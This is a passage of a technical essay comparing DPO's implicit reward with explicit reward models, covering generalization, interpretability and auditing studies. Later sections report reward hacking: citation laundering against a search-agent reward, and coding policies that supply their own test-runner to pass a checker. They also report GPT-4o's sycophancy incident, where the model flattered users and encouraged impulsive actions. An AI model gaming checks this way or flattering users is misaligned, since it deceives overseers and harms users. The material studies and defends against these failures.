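The implicit reward instead uses the probability of each token in the answer. The model computes each probability from its representation of the text before that token, using a separate set of weights for every token in its vocabulary.

Razin and colleagues ask how one training step on a labeled pair changes the score of some other answer, ȳ, to a prompt x̄. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that training changes only the final weights and leaves the representations fixed. For the explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

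h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)]

A new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. The formula doesn't use the words themselves, so if the representations capture meaning, the step also raises the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer, even if the two share no words.

For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient, ρ. When the tokens match, ρ is positive, so the new answer gains from resembling the chosen one. When they differ,

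ρ = Σ_v π(v | new context) π(v | training context) − π(new token | training context) − π(training token | new context)

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is likely to be negative when each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do.

Suppose that in both contexts the policy gives "gladly" and "happily" a 40% chance each and some third word 20%. The sum over the vocabulary is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. If the chosen answer contains "gladly", ρ is +0.56 for a new answer with "gladly" in that place and −0.44 for one with "happily". Raising the probability of one word takes probability away from its synonyms. The signs reverse for rejected answers, so a paraphrase of a rejected answer can become more probable.

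The effect is easiest to see with one-word answers. Suppose we train a model to prefer "yes" over "no", then test whether its implicit reward ranks "sure" above "nope". The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", so each step changes only the weights for those two words. The weights for "sure" and "nope" don't change, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts.

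Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on such unseen words is exactly 50%, the same as guessing. The explicit reward model can rank "sure" above "nope" as long as the representation of "sure" lies on the same side as that of "yes". The proof covers only one-word answers and fixed representations, so experiments are needed to show whether the effect holds in ordinary training.

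### Tests on paraphrases, chat and math

The first experiment used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree, labeled chosen, and four that disagree, labeled rejected. They trained both kinds of reward from four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, updating all the weights. They then tested the rewards on the original answers and on paraphrases of them.

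Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward model stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's accuracy was 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the implicit reward ranked nearly all the paraphrased pairs backwards. This fits the analysis of synonyms, in which paraphrases of chosen answers lose and paraphrases of rejected answers gain.

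The experiment's training data has only eight different answers, which strongly encourages a model to learn specific words. Razin and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds. They trained one set of rewards on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to math problems.

The UltraFeedback rewards were tested on answers that GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated into French or Spanish, and on math and code as unfamiliar subjects. The RewardMATH rewards were tested on a different set of math problems for new wording, and on chat and code as unfamiliar subjects. The table gives average ranking accuracy.

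| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward model does clearly better than the implicit reward on new wording. The gap is largest in math, where the implicit reward is barely better than guessing. On UltraFeedback the gap is 6.3 points, much smaller than in the Persona experiment, perhaps because varied training answers make it harder to rely on a few words.

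When both are trained on chat and then judge math and code, the implicit reward is nearly 10 points more accurate than the explicit reward model. The token-based explanation predicts that explicit reward models lose their advantage on new subjects, but not that they fall behind. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. After training on math alone, neither reward could judge chat or code.

The held-out results on UltraFeedback also conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found no difference on familiar data. Razin and colleagues suggest that held-out chat answers resemble a change of wording, since they express similar content in different words. That does not explain why Lin and colleagues saw no gap, but their training settings may have mattered. They trained the implicit reward for two epochs and the explicit reward for one, with different learning rates.

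Two other differences between the rewards could have caused the gap. The implicit reward uses representations of unfinished answers, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested the first by training explicit reward models on representations from every point in the answer, and the second by training implicit rewards without a reference model. Neither difference explained the gap.

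In a similar result on summaries, Swamy and colleagues found that implicit rewards without a reference model were more accurate than DPO's but less accurate than explicit reward models, even on data like the training set. Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities, as DPO does, may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, but most explanations of the gap with explicit reward models still have to start from the use of token probabilities.

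### Whether generating is the harder task

Swamy and colleagues attribute DPO's disadvantage to a gap between generation and verification. Recognizing a good summary may be much simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn the simpler task, while DPO has to learn a policy directly from the comparisons. RLHF then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

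This would also explain how a separate reward model can help even though it adds no information about people's preferences. If simple functions are easier to learn from limited data, the reward model can generalize better from the same data.

To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that a difference between optimizers could not affect the result. In the offline version, the policy trained on the original comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post and trained on the best and worst, as ranked by a reward model trained on the same comparisons. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online version's win rate was higher by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data.

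Several other explanations had less support. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. Online training also improved a DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model, so the advantage did not depend on a reward model's ability to use more varied data.

Two further tests were meant to remove the gap between generation and verification. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which makes generation much easier. In the other, the reward was the number of words a summary shared, in the same order, with a human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human-written summary, and a policy that knew that summary could copy it. Online training improved on DPO by about one point at most in the first test and not at all in the second, as the explanation predicts.

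Razin and colleagues object that an implicit reward can learn to recognize correct answers without the policy learning to generate them. A correct answer can score well because it has become more likely than it was under the reference model, even if it is still extremely unlikely. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ points above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still find one only once in about 45 million attempts.

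Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe no efficient method can find one in every network that has one. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B, with valid cycles as chosen answers and invalid routes as rejected ones. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The policy used to compute the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

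This result is a strong counterexample to Swamy and colleagues' claim that implicit rewards rank less accurately because they must also learn to generate, which makes what they have to learn more complex. However, one artificial task cannot show that this complexity never matters, and it does matter in the two-token task of Shi and colleagues.

The objection also leaves much of Swamy and colleagues' main argument intact, because that argument is about the quality of the trained policy. A DPO policy that recognizes Hamiltonian cycles but cannot produce them is still a poor policy for that task. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation gap may explain differences between DPO and RLHF policies, and suggest that reliance on particular tokens is another cause. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments so far do not show how much each contributes.

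### What ranking accuracy implies about the policy

A DPO policy whose implicit reward ranks answers accurately can still be more likely to write the worse answer. Yang and colleagues describe cases in which training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, but not enough to make it the more likely answer. Suppose the reference model is about 3,000 times more likely to write the rejected answer, a log-probability gap of −8. If training with β = 0.1 shifts the gap to −2, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by 0.6 points, yet the policy is still about seven times more likely to write the rejected answer. The best RLHF policy can also be more likely to write the rejected answer.

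Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows. In this example, the weight would fall only from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.31 when the two answers became equally likely. The shrinking weight would be a serious obstacle only if the reference model favored the rejected answer much more strongly.

Low accuracy reveals more about a DPO policy than about an RLHF policy, because every ranking error by an implicit reward means training shifted the policy's probabilities in the wrong direction. In the Persona experiment, training had raised the probability of reworded disagreement relative to reworded agreement in about 98% of test pairs. This shift might rarely show in the policy's output if the policy nearly always used the phrases from its training data. A ranking error by an explicit reward model affects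 the policy only if answers of that kind come up during reinforcement learning.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Explicit reward models separated answers more widely, relative to the overall spread of each reward's scores, in all six of Razin and colleagues' test categories. This was true even for math and code after training on chat, where the explicit models were less accurate but had an average gap of 0.81 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for the implicit reward. Wider gaps can speed up reinforcement learning, because the policy gets little guidance when all its answers score about the same.

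The most direct evidence that better ranking leads to better policies comes from using each reward to select answers. Swamy and colleagues generated many summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the reward models' order by win rate came to match their order by accuracy on held-out comparisons, with explicit reward models first and DPO's implicit rewards last.

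Lin and colleagues used either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. Their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model began with a win rate of 5.9% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and one round of ordinary DPO raised it to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

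## What can be inspected in an explicit and in an implicit reward

Developers can still inspect the reward after dropping the separate reward model, because anyone with a DPO policy and its reference model can compute a reward for any answer. How much they can learn depends on how well they can query the evaluator, interpret its scores and examine its workings. Explicit reward models are easy to query, but researchers only partly understand their scores and understand their workings less. Implicit rewards are about as easy to query, but their scores are harder to interpret, and a good score may be little help in predicting what the policy will write.

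### Scoring every one-word answer

An explicit reward model can score any text, including answers that no sensible policy would write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this to test ten open reward models, all built from Gemma or Llama language models and ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for a Gemma model and about 128,000 for a Llama model.

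Of two reward models from the same developer, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and the Llama model to versions of "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that such words appear mainly in the rejected answers of safety datasets, so the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves.

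The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 visitors ranked some 7,500 people, things and ideas by choosing between pairs. On average, a reward model and the visitors agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the reward models' average rank for it was about 6,600th. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, but these differences hardly explain such a large gap.

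There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so the researchers searched for high-scoring ones with a method others had developed for attacking chatbots. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored the word "LIFE" at 9.4 with Markdown asterisks before it and a period after it, while the highest-scoring single token got 4.6. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that difference would mean people choose the formatted answer over the single token more than 99% of the time.

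The sweep is limited because users rarely want one-word answers. It also tests the reward model alone, and a policy trained against that model under a KL penalty may never write the answers at either end of the list.

### What the scores measure

Explicit scores from different reward models are not on a common scale. Across the ten models, the average score for a token ranged from −30 to +17, so a score of 5 would be high for one model and low for another. The ranking within one model is meaningful, but it reflects more than people's preferences. Most of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Common words also tend to be more positive, and after the researchers controlled for this, the preference for common words remained in two, five or eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt.

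A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this with lists of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value, agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). The researchers gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

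When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. A Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap in values was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference. A reward model that started from Qwen still differed from the other two at that point.

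These experiments used small models and mainly one pair of values, so the figure of 100,000 may not hold for larger models or other values. But they show that an explicit score can combine the labelers' choices with leanings that no labeler expressed.

### Looking inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features match a recognizable topic or behavior. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to two reward models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

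The researchers first looked for features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating. To check GPT-4o's ratings, people rated 500 random features and gave the same rating in over 80% of cases.

Next, the researchers used the 32 features to find the training pairs that most strongly favored safe answers. They reversed the labels on 5% of the pairs and trained new reward models. The table compares scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models, when pairs were chosen this way, at random, or by the gap between their reward scores.

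| How the researchers chose the 5% | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Only the safety features damaged judgments about safety while leaving judgments about ordinary chat intact, so they must track something specific to safety. They were less useful for repair, since removing the 4% of pairs that scored worst on them raised the safety score by just under two points in both models.

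These tests change the training data, so they show that the features help find influential pairs. They don't show that the reward model computes its score from those features. Testing that would require switching features off and measuring the effect on the score. The feature labels may also be inaccurate. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as marking content that engages in or promotes harm, but by the paper's formula, its score of 0.59 means it was more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. It may respond to any discussion of harmful subjects, including refusals.

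In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two answers and name, in plain language, behaviors such as breaking a process into steps that might explain why a reward model prefers one of them. To test an explanation, another model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, adding the behavior should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. He and colleagues then trained the explainer further with DPO, using explanations that passed both tests as chosen answers and others as rejected ones.

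On new pairs from three reward models, the trained explainers passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without that training. Yet the trained explainers' explanations correctly predicted which answer the reward model preferred 82% to 92% of the time. An explanation can evidently describe a real difference between two answers without identifying what caused the difference in score. Some failures may also come from the rewriting, since it is hard to add one behavior to a text without changing anything else.

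Using this method on 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six plausible ways in which an answer might gain points without improving, including padding, restating the user's details and quoting a confidence level. They then fine-tuned the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these traits. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the six traits accounts for less than a third of the gain.

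### Querying an implicit reward

Running an answer once through the policy and once through the reference model gives its implicit reward and a score for each token. In Rafailov and colleagues' Reddit example, the token scores changed mainly at the false words.

Scoring every single token takes little compute with an implicit reward. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary after one pass over the prompt, so the sweep needs only two passes, one through the trained model and one through the reference model. An explicit reward model needs 256,000, one for each token. The compute needed for so many passes was one reason Christian and colleagues tested their ten reward models on selected nouns instead of whole vocabularies.

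Their 2026 study includes a sweep of this kind. For any two language models, the difference in log-probabilities defines the reward that would turn the first into the second. The researchers computed this reward for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the prompt about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above a pair of Markdown asterisks. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which matches the pattern in the explicit reward models.

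To get this result, however, they had to adjust the implicit reward. Raw differences in log-probability can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore multiplied each difference by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The table applies this to two invented cases, with β = 0.1 for the implicit reward.

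| Token | p | q | Implicit reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible word | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| A junk token | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 0.69 | 0.000000003 |

The implicit reward favors the junk token by a factor of ten, although the second model would write it only once in a billion attempts. Weighting puts the sensible word far ahead. But the weighted score is close to zero for every answer that both models almost never write, so it could not reveal a fault like the low scores for words about minority groups, which appeared at the bottom of the lists in the explicit sweep. The raw implicit reward covers those answers but mixes them with noise.

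In the test closest to DPO, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and compared it with the original Gemma. On prompts held out of training, the weighted score ranked all ten words as the top ten tokens, while the raw difference did not recover all ten. The researchers did not compare a DPO policy with its reference model, so the study shows that the method can detect a deliberate change, but not how well it would reveal what a policy has learned from thousands of varied comparisons.

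The single-pass sweep also measures something slightly different from the explicit one. An explicit reward model scores "Love" as a complete answer, while the first pass of a language model gives the probability that an answer begins with "Love". The list of tokens that Llama favored more than Gemma did includes "That", "Un", "Cur" and "Lib", which look like the beginnings of longer answers. To score complete one-word answers, a developer would also need the probability that the answer stops after that word, which takes another pass for each word.

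### Why implicit scores are harder to interpret

Implicit rewards, like explicit scores, can compare only answers to the same prompt. Three other difficulties come from the way DPO defines the reward.

Length directly affects an answer's implicit reward, which is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in two answers by 0.05. With β = 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 and one of 400 tokens gets 2.0. The implicit reward then predicts that people choose the longer answer 82% of the time, even though training has changed both equally per token. Dividing by length removes this effect, but the result is no longer the reward that DPO fitted to people's choices. An explicit reward model can also learn to favor long answers, but its formula does not sum a score over tokens.

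The implicit reward also depends on the reference model, so it shows only what changed relative to that model. If a developer runs several rounds of DPO and uses each round's result as the next reference model, the latest implicit reward covers only the last round. It also leaves out values from pretraining. For example, if the reference model answers "love" 60% of the time and DPO leaves that unchanged, the implicit reward for "love" is zero. Someone who inspects only the implicit reward would miss the leaning that the value-bias study found in Gemma.

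The third difficulty is that log-probabilities also reflect fluency. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues ranked tokens by the plain log-probabilities of Gemma models, and words such as "The" and "A" often came near the top. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes much of this effect, because "The" was already common before training, but SimPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF omit this step. Even after the subtraction, the score can reflect habits of style. In the comparison of Gemma and Llama, the Markdown asterisks had a larger absolute score than "Love".

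These problems would affect the other inspection methods too. RewardExplainer needs only the scores of an answer before and after a rewrite, so it could run on an implicit reward. But Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend heavily on particular words, so a drop in the score might come from the rewrite's new wording rather than from the missing behavior.

Sparse autoencoders can also be trained on a policy, and Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to study how RLHF changes a language model. But an implicit reward is the difference between two networks' outputs, so researchers would have to explain both networks or find features that account for the difference.

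### A perfect reward and unchanged answers

An implicit reward can look perfect while the policy behaves as it did before. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report such a case from the first generation of their 1.7-billion-parameter language model for Brazilian Portuguese. The model complied with harmful requests. Its developers built preference pairs with a refusal as the chosen answer and the model's own harmful reply as the rejected one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO at β = 0.1.

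After 153 steps, the implicit reward ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. But the policy refused none of 16 harmful requests that the developers had kept out of training, and they report that its freely written answers had not changed.

The reported rewards show how large the hidden change was. The chosen refusals had an average implicit reward of +0.85, which means a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times more likely. The rejected replies had become about six times less likely.

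Behavior can stay the same despite this because the figures are for whole answers. Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens and the gain is spread evenly over them. Each token is then only about 19% more likely. If the policy used to begin with a refusing word 1% of the time, it now does so 1.2% of the time, and otherwise it still starts to comply. Menezes and colleagues make the same point more generally. They explain that DPO's metrics are computed by feeding the policy a recorded answer and checking the probability of each next token, so most of a refusal's score comes from tokens predicted after the refusal has already begun.

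PPO's reward curve would have shown the problem if the reward model scored refusals above harmful replies. The curve plots the average score of answers the policy has just written, so it would have stayed low for as long as the policy kept complying with harmful requests. DPO's curve, also called "reward", is computed from answers recorded before training.

The model refused in none of only 16 attempts, so its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 20%, and the developers did not repeat the run. The case is an extreme example of the weak link between an implicit reward's accuracy and the quality of the policy's answers. A developer can easily detect this failure by letting the policy answer some prompts. The team eventually solved the problem by training a second-generation model to imitate refusals, and that model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests.

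### Whether explicit reward models were transparent to begin with

Arguably, DPO removes little transparency because an explicit reward model is itself an opaque network, and research on explicit models largely supports this. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of queries to learn that two reward models from one developer favor different values, and the best verbal explanations of their scores fail a two-way test more than half the time.

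On this view, DPO removes a separate reward model that developers can query directly. Christian and colleagues similarly describe what is lost as "an explicit, inspectable" reward model. Such a model can score a finished answer without a second network, including answers that the policy almost never writes. Those answers matter because the policy may start writing them as training continues. A separate model also lets a developer trace a fault to the reward instead of the policy. Under DPO, the implicit reward depends on the policy itself, so when a good answer gets a low reward, the developer has no independent score to compare it with.

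People outside the developer's organization, however, can sometimes inspect an implicit reward more easily than an explicit one. According to Christian and colleagues, no major laboratory had openly released a reward model by the time of their 2025 study, and the ten they tested came from smaller teams and academic groups. Anyone can compute the implicit reward of an open DPO policy, as long as the developer also publishes the reference model.

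## Auditing and correcting the evaluator separately from the policy

Developers can test a separate evaluator before training, check its outputs during training, trace a fault to it afterwards, replace it, or give it to another team to examine. Such audits have found faults, though sometimes only after the faults had reached users. A method that drops only the critic keeps all these options, but DPO has no separate evaluator in its training loop, so the main things left to audit are the preference data and any model that labeled them.

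### Testing a reward before training

Developers can test a reward by giving it cases for which they already know the right result. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, language models that look up passages and cite them in their answers. The reward is a formula rather than a trained network. It adds points for a correct answer and supporting evidence, and subtracts points for searches, invalid actions and several kinds of suspicious behavior.

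The researchers took logged attempts, made one change to each that should lower its score, and compared the scores before and after. One edit deleted every search but kept the answer and its citations. Another replaced a citation with the number of a passage that does not exist. The third, which they call citation laundering, replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. The reward failed a test if the edited attempt scored at least as high as the original.

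On 593 questions, the reward passed every test of the first two kinds. Laundering succeeded on 4.3% of questions when a simple text-matching rule picked the new citation, and on 6.7% when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to eight candidates. After they added a penalty of 1.2 points for citing a passage the agent had not retrieved, laundering succeeded on none of the 593 questions, so its true success rate on similar questions and edits is probably below 0.5%.

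A stricter reward with more penalties did worse than this simple repair. In one case, laundering a citation raised the original score by 0.81 points, and the new penalty turned this gain into a loss of 0.39. But the stricter reward also deducted 0.8 points for citing passages outside the benchmark's list of supporting evidence. The unedited answer already had that deduction and the edit removed it, so laundering gained 0.41 points. On average, laundering lowered the score more under the stricter reward than under the simple repair, so a developer who looked only at the averages would have chosen the stricter reward, even though laundering succeeded against it on 3.4% of questions.

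Liu and colleagues needed no training run for these tests because they replayed existing attempts. People outside the developer's team can do similar work. For example, Christian and colleagues studied ten of other groups' reward models without needing a policy trained on any of them.

However, a better reward does not guarantee a better policy. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO that differed only in the new penalty. With the penalty, citation precision was 2.0 percentage points higher and the rate of unsupported citations was 1.7 points lower. But the penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 training answers and changed the advantages in just five groups. With so few changes and only one training run per reward, ordinary variation between runs could also explain the improvement. Laundering did not become rarer. The policy trained without the penalty never did it in 3,840 test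 answers, and the policy trained with it did so seven times.

The same kind of test would work on a trained reward model, because it requires only scores. Training a reward model leaves the policy unchanged, so a developer can test the reward model before using it. With DPO, the implicit reward is zero for every answer before training, so there is nothing to test until the policy has changed. Any fault the developer then finds is one the policy has already learned, and the developer has to discard or repair that policy.

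### Checking verdicts during training

Tests before training can miss faults that appear only in answers the policy has not written yet. Developers can therefore recheck some answers during training with a slower, more reliable evaluator. Moya and colleagues did this in their digit experiment by auditing a sample of accepted answers. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which answers to recheck when the budget covers only some, and what score to give an answer that fails.

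Their main experiment used programming problems from LeetCode. The ordinary checker ran a set of tests, but an answer could define its own test-running function, which the checker would then use. The stronger checker ran the problem's real tests. The researchers started with a version of Qwen3-4B in which 24% of answers were hacks, meaning they passed the ordinary checker but failed the stronger one. They then trained it for 40 more steps with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers.

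An accepted answer earned 3.5 points and a rejected one earned 0.5. The table shows how often the policy produced hacks in the last ten steps, with ranges across three runs.

| Accepted answers rechecked | New score for a hack | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| 33%, picked individually at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
| 33%, in whole groups picked at random | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
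| 33%, in whole groups with the fewest accepted answers | −2.5 | Near zero |
| Eight groups with the fewest accepted answers | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| Eight groups with the fewest accepted answers | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |

The score an audit gives to hacks matters because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose a group contains four hacks scored 3.5 and twelve ordinary failures scored 0.5. The mean is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 points above it and each failure 0.75 below. If an audit lowers the hacks to 0.5, all sixteen answers have the same score and the group has no effect on the policy. Hacks in other groups are still reinforced, and nothing counteracts that. If the audit instead lowers the hacks to −2.5, the mean becomes −0.25. Each hack is then 2.25 points below it and each failure 0.75 above, the exact reverse of the original differences. This is why rechecking every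 answer and scoring hacks as ordinary failures still left some hacking, while rechecking a third of the answers with the harsher score almost eliminated it.

The choice of groups matters because GRPO reinforces rare successes most. In a group of 16, a hack has an advantage of about 3.75 if it is the only accepted answer, but only 0.56 if it is one of twelve. Starting with the groups that have the fewest accepted answers therefore catches the hacks that would have moved the policy furthest. The runs that did this also used about half as many rechecks as the runs that chose answers at random, because the budget was a share of accepted answers and there were fewer of these as hacking disappeared.

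Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a second environment, where a 3-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code. Hacking ended at 0.08% with targeted audits and 50.1% when the researchers picked groups at random, although they ran the random version only once. Targeted audits did not work with every budget. In LeetCode, rechecking 10% of accepted answers left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while rechecking 20% brought it below 0.3%. In another run, rechecking 10% was enough when the researchers roughly tripled the strength of each correction.

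These audits correct individual scores but don't fix the ordinary checker. They also depend on the stronger checker, which Li and colleagues assume is always right. If it has blind spots, training will push the policy toward them. Chat answers have no equivalent of a full test suite. The nearest substitute is careful human review, and reviewers often disagree.

### Tracing a fault after release

Users noticed a fault in OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 models before the company understood it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. This looked like a harmless quirk at first, but mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that they were concentrated in answers to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted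 for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its answers mentioned them at nearly 80 times the rate of other answers.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could explain part of the pattern. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared the scores each reward gave during reinforcement learning to answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

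That did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality, since the reward applied only when that personality was active. OpenAI therefore tracked the frequency of creature words through training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The habit had spread from the rewarded answers to the policy's answers in general. Some of the policy's answers had also gone into later fine-tuning data, which gave the habit a second way to spread.

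OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, telling the model to avoid such words. Removing a reward changes future training, but it doesn't correct a policy that has already learned from that reward or a dataset that contains the policy's answers.

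A fault can be hard to see when several rewards act together, as an earlier case shows. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time. The evidence for the cause is therefore weaker than in the goblin case, where the company compared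 a single reward's scores on answers to the same tasks.

Rewards that look sound individually can fail when combined, and testing each one separately would not reveal the failure. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one under the primary reward and 0.6 points higher under user ratings. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.68 points. With equal weights it wins by only 0.2, and adding a third reward that favors flattery by slightly more than 0.2 would reverse the result.

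Both cases support the argument for separate rewards, because OpenAI could identify a particular reward, examine what it favored and change it without redesigning everything else. But this did not prevent either failure. As far as OpenAI's account shows, no one had tested the Nerdy reward for creature words before using it, and in 2025 the company had no release test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and a small user trial both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. The company later decided that behavior problems should be able to block a release.

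OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o failure by restoring an older policy, which took about 24 hours. A developer could do the same with a DPO policy. Being able to audit the reward helps with the next training run, but restoring a saved policy that worked is the quickest way to protect users.

### What DPO leaves to audit

DPO gets its standard for a good answer from labeled pairs. A developer can store, test and correct these pairs without changing the policy, so DPO still allows one form of separate auditing. For example, a developer using DPO could have looked for the goblin problem by counting creature words in the chosen and rejected answers.

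The labels can also come from a model. Lin and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both used reward models to label new answers for DPO, and a developer can also use a judge model. Such a pipeline still has a separate evaluator, but it labels the answers before the policy trains. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that training on an AI judge's feedback passes on the judge's blind spots and biases. This applies to DPO as much as to reinforcement learning, because the DPO loss treats a judge's label the same as a person's.

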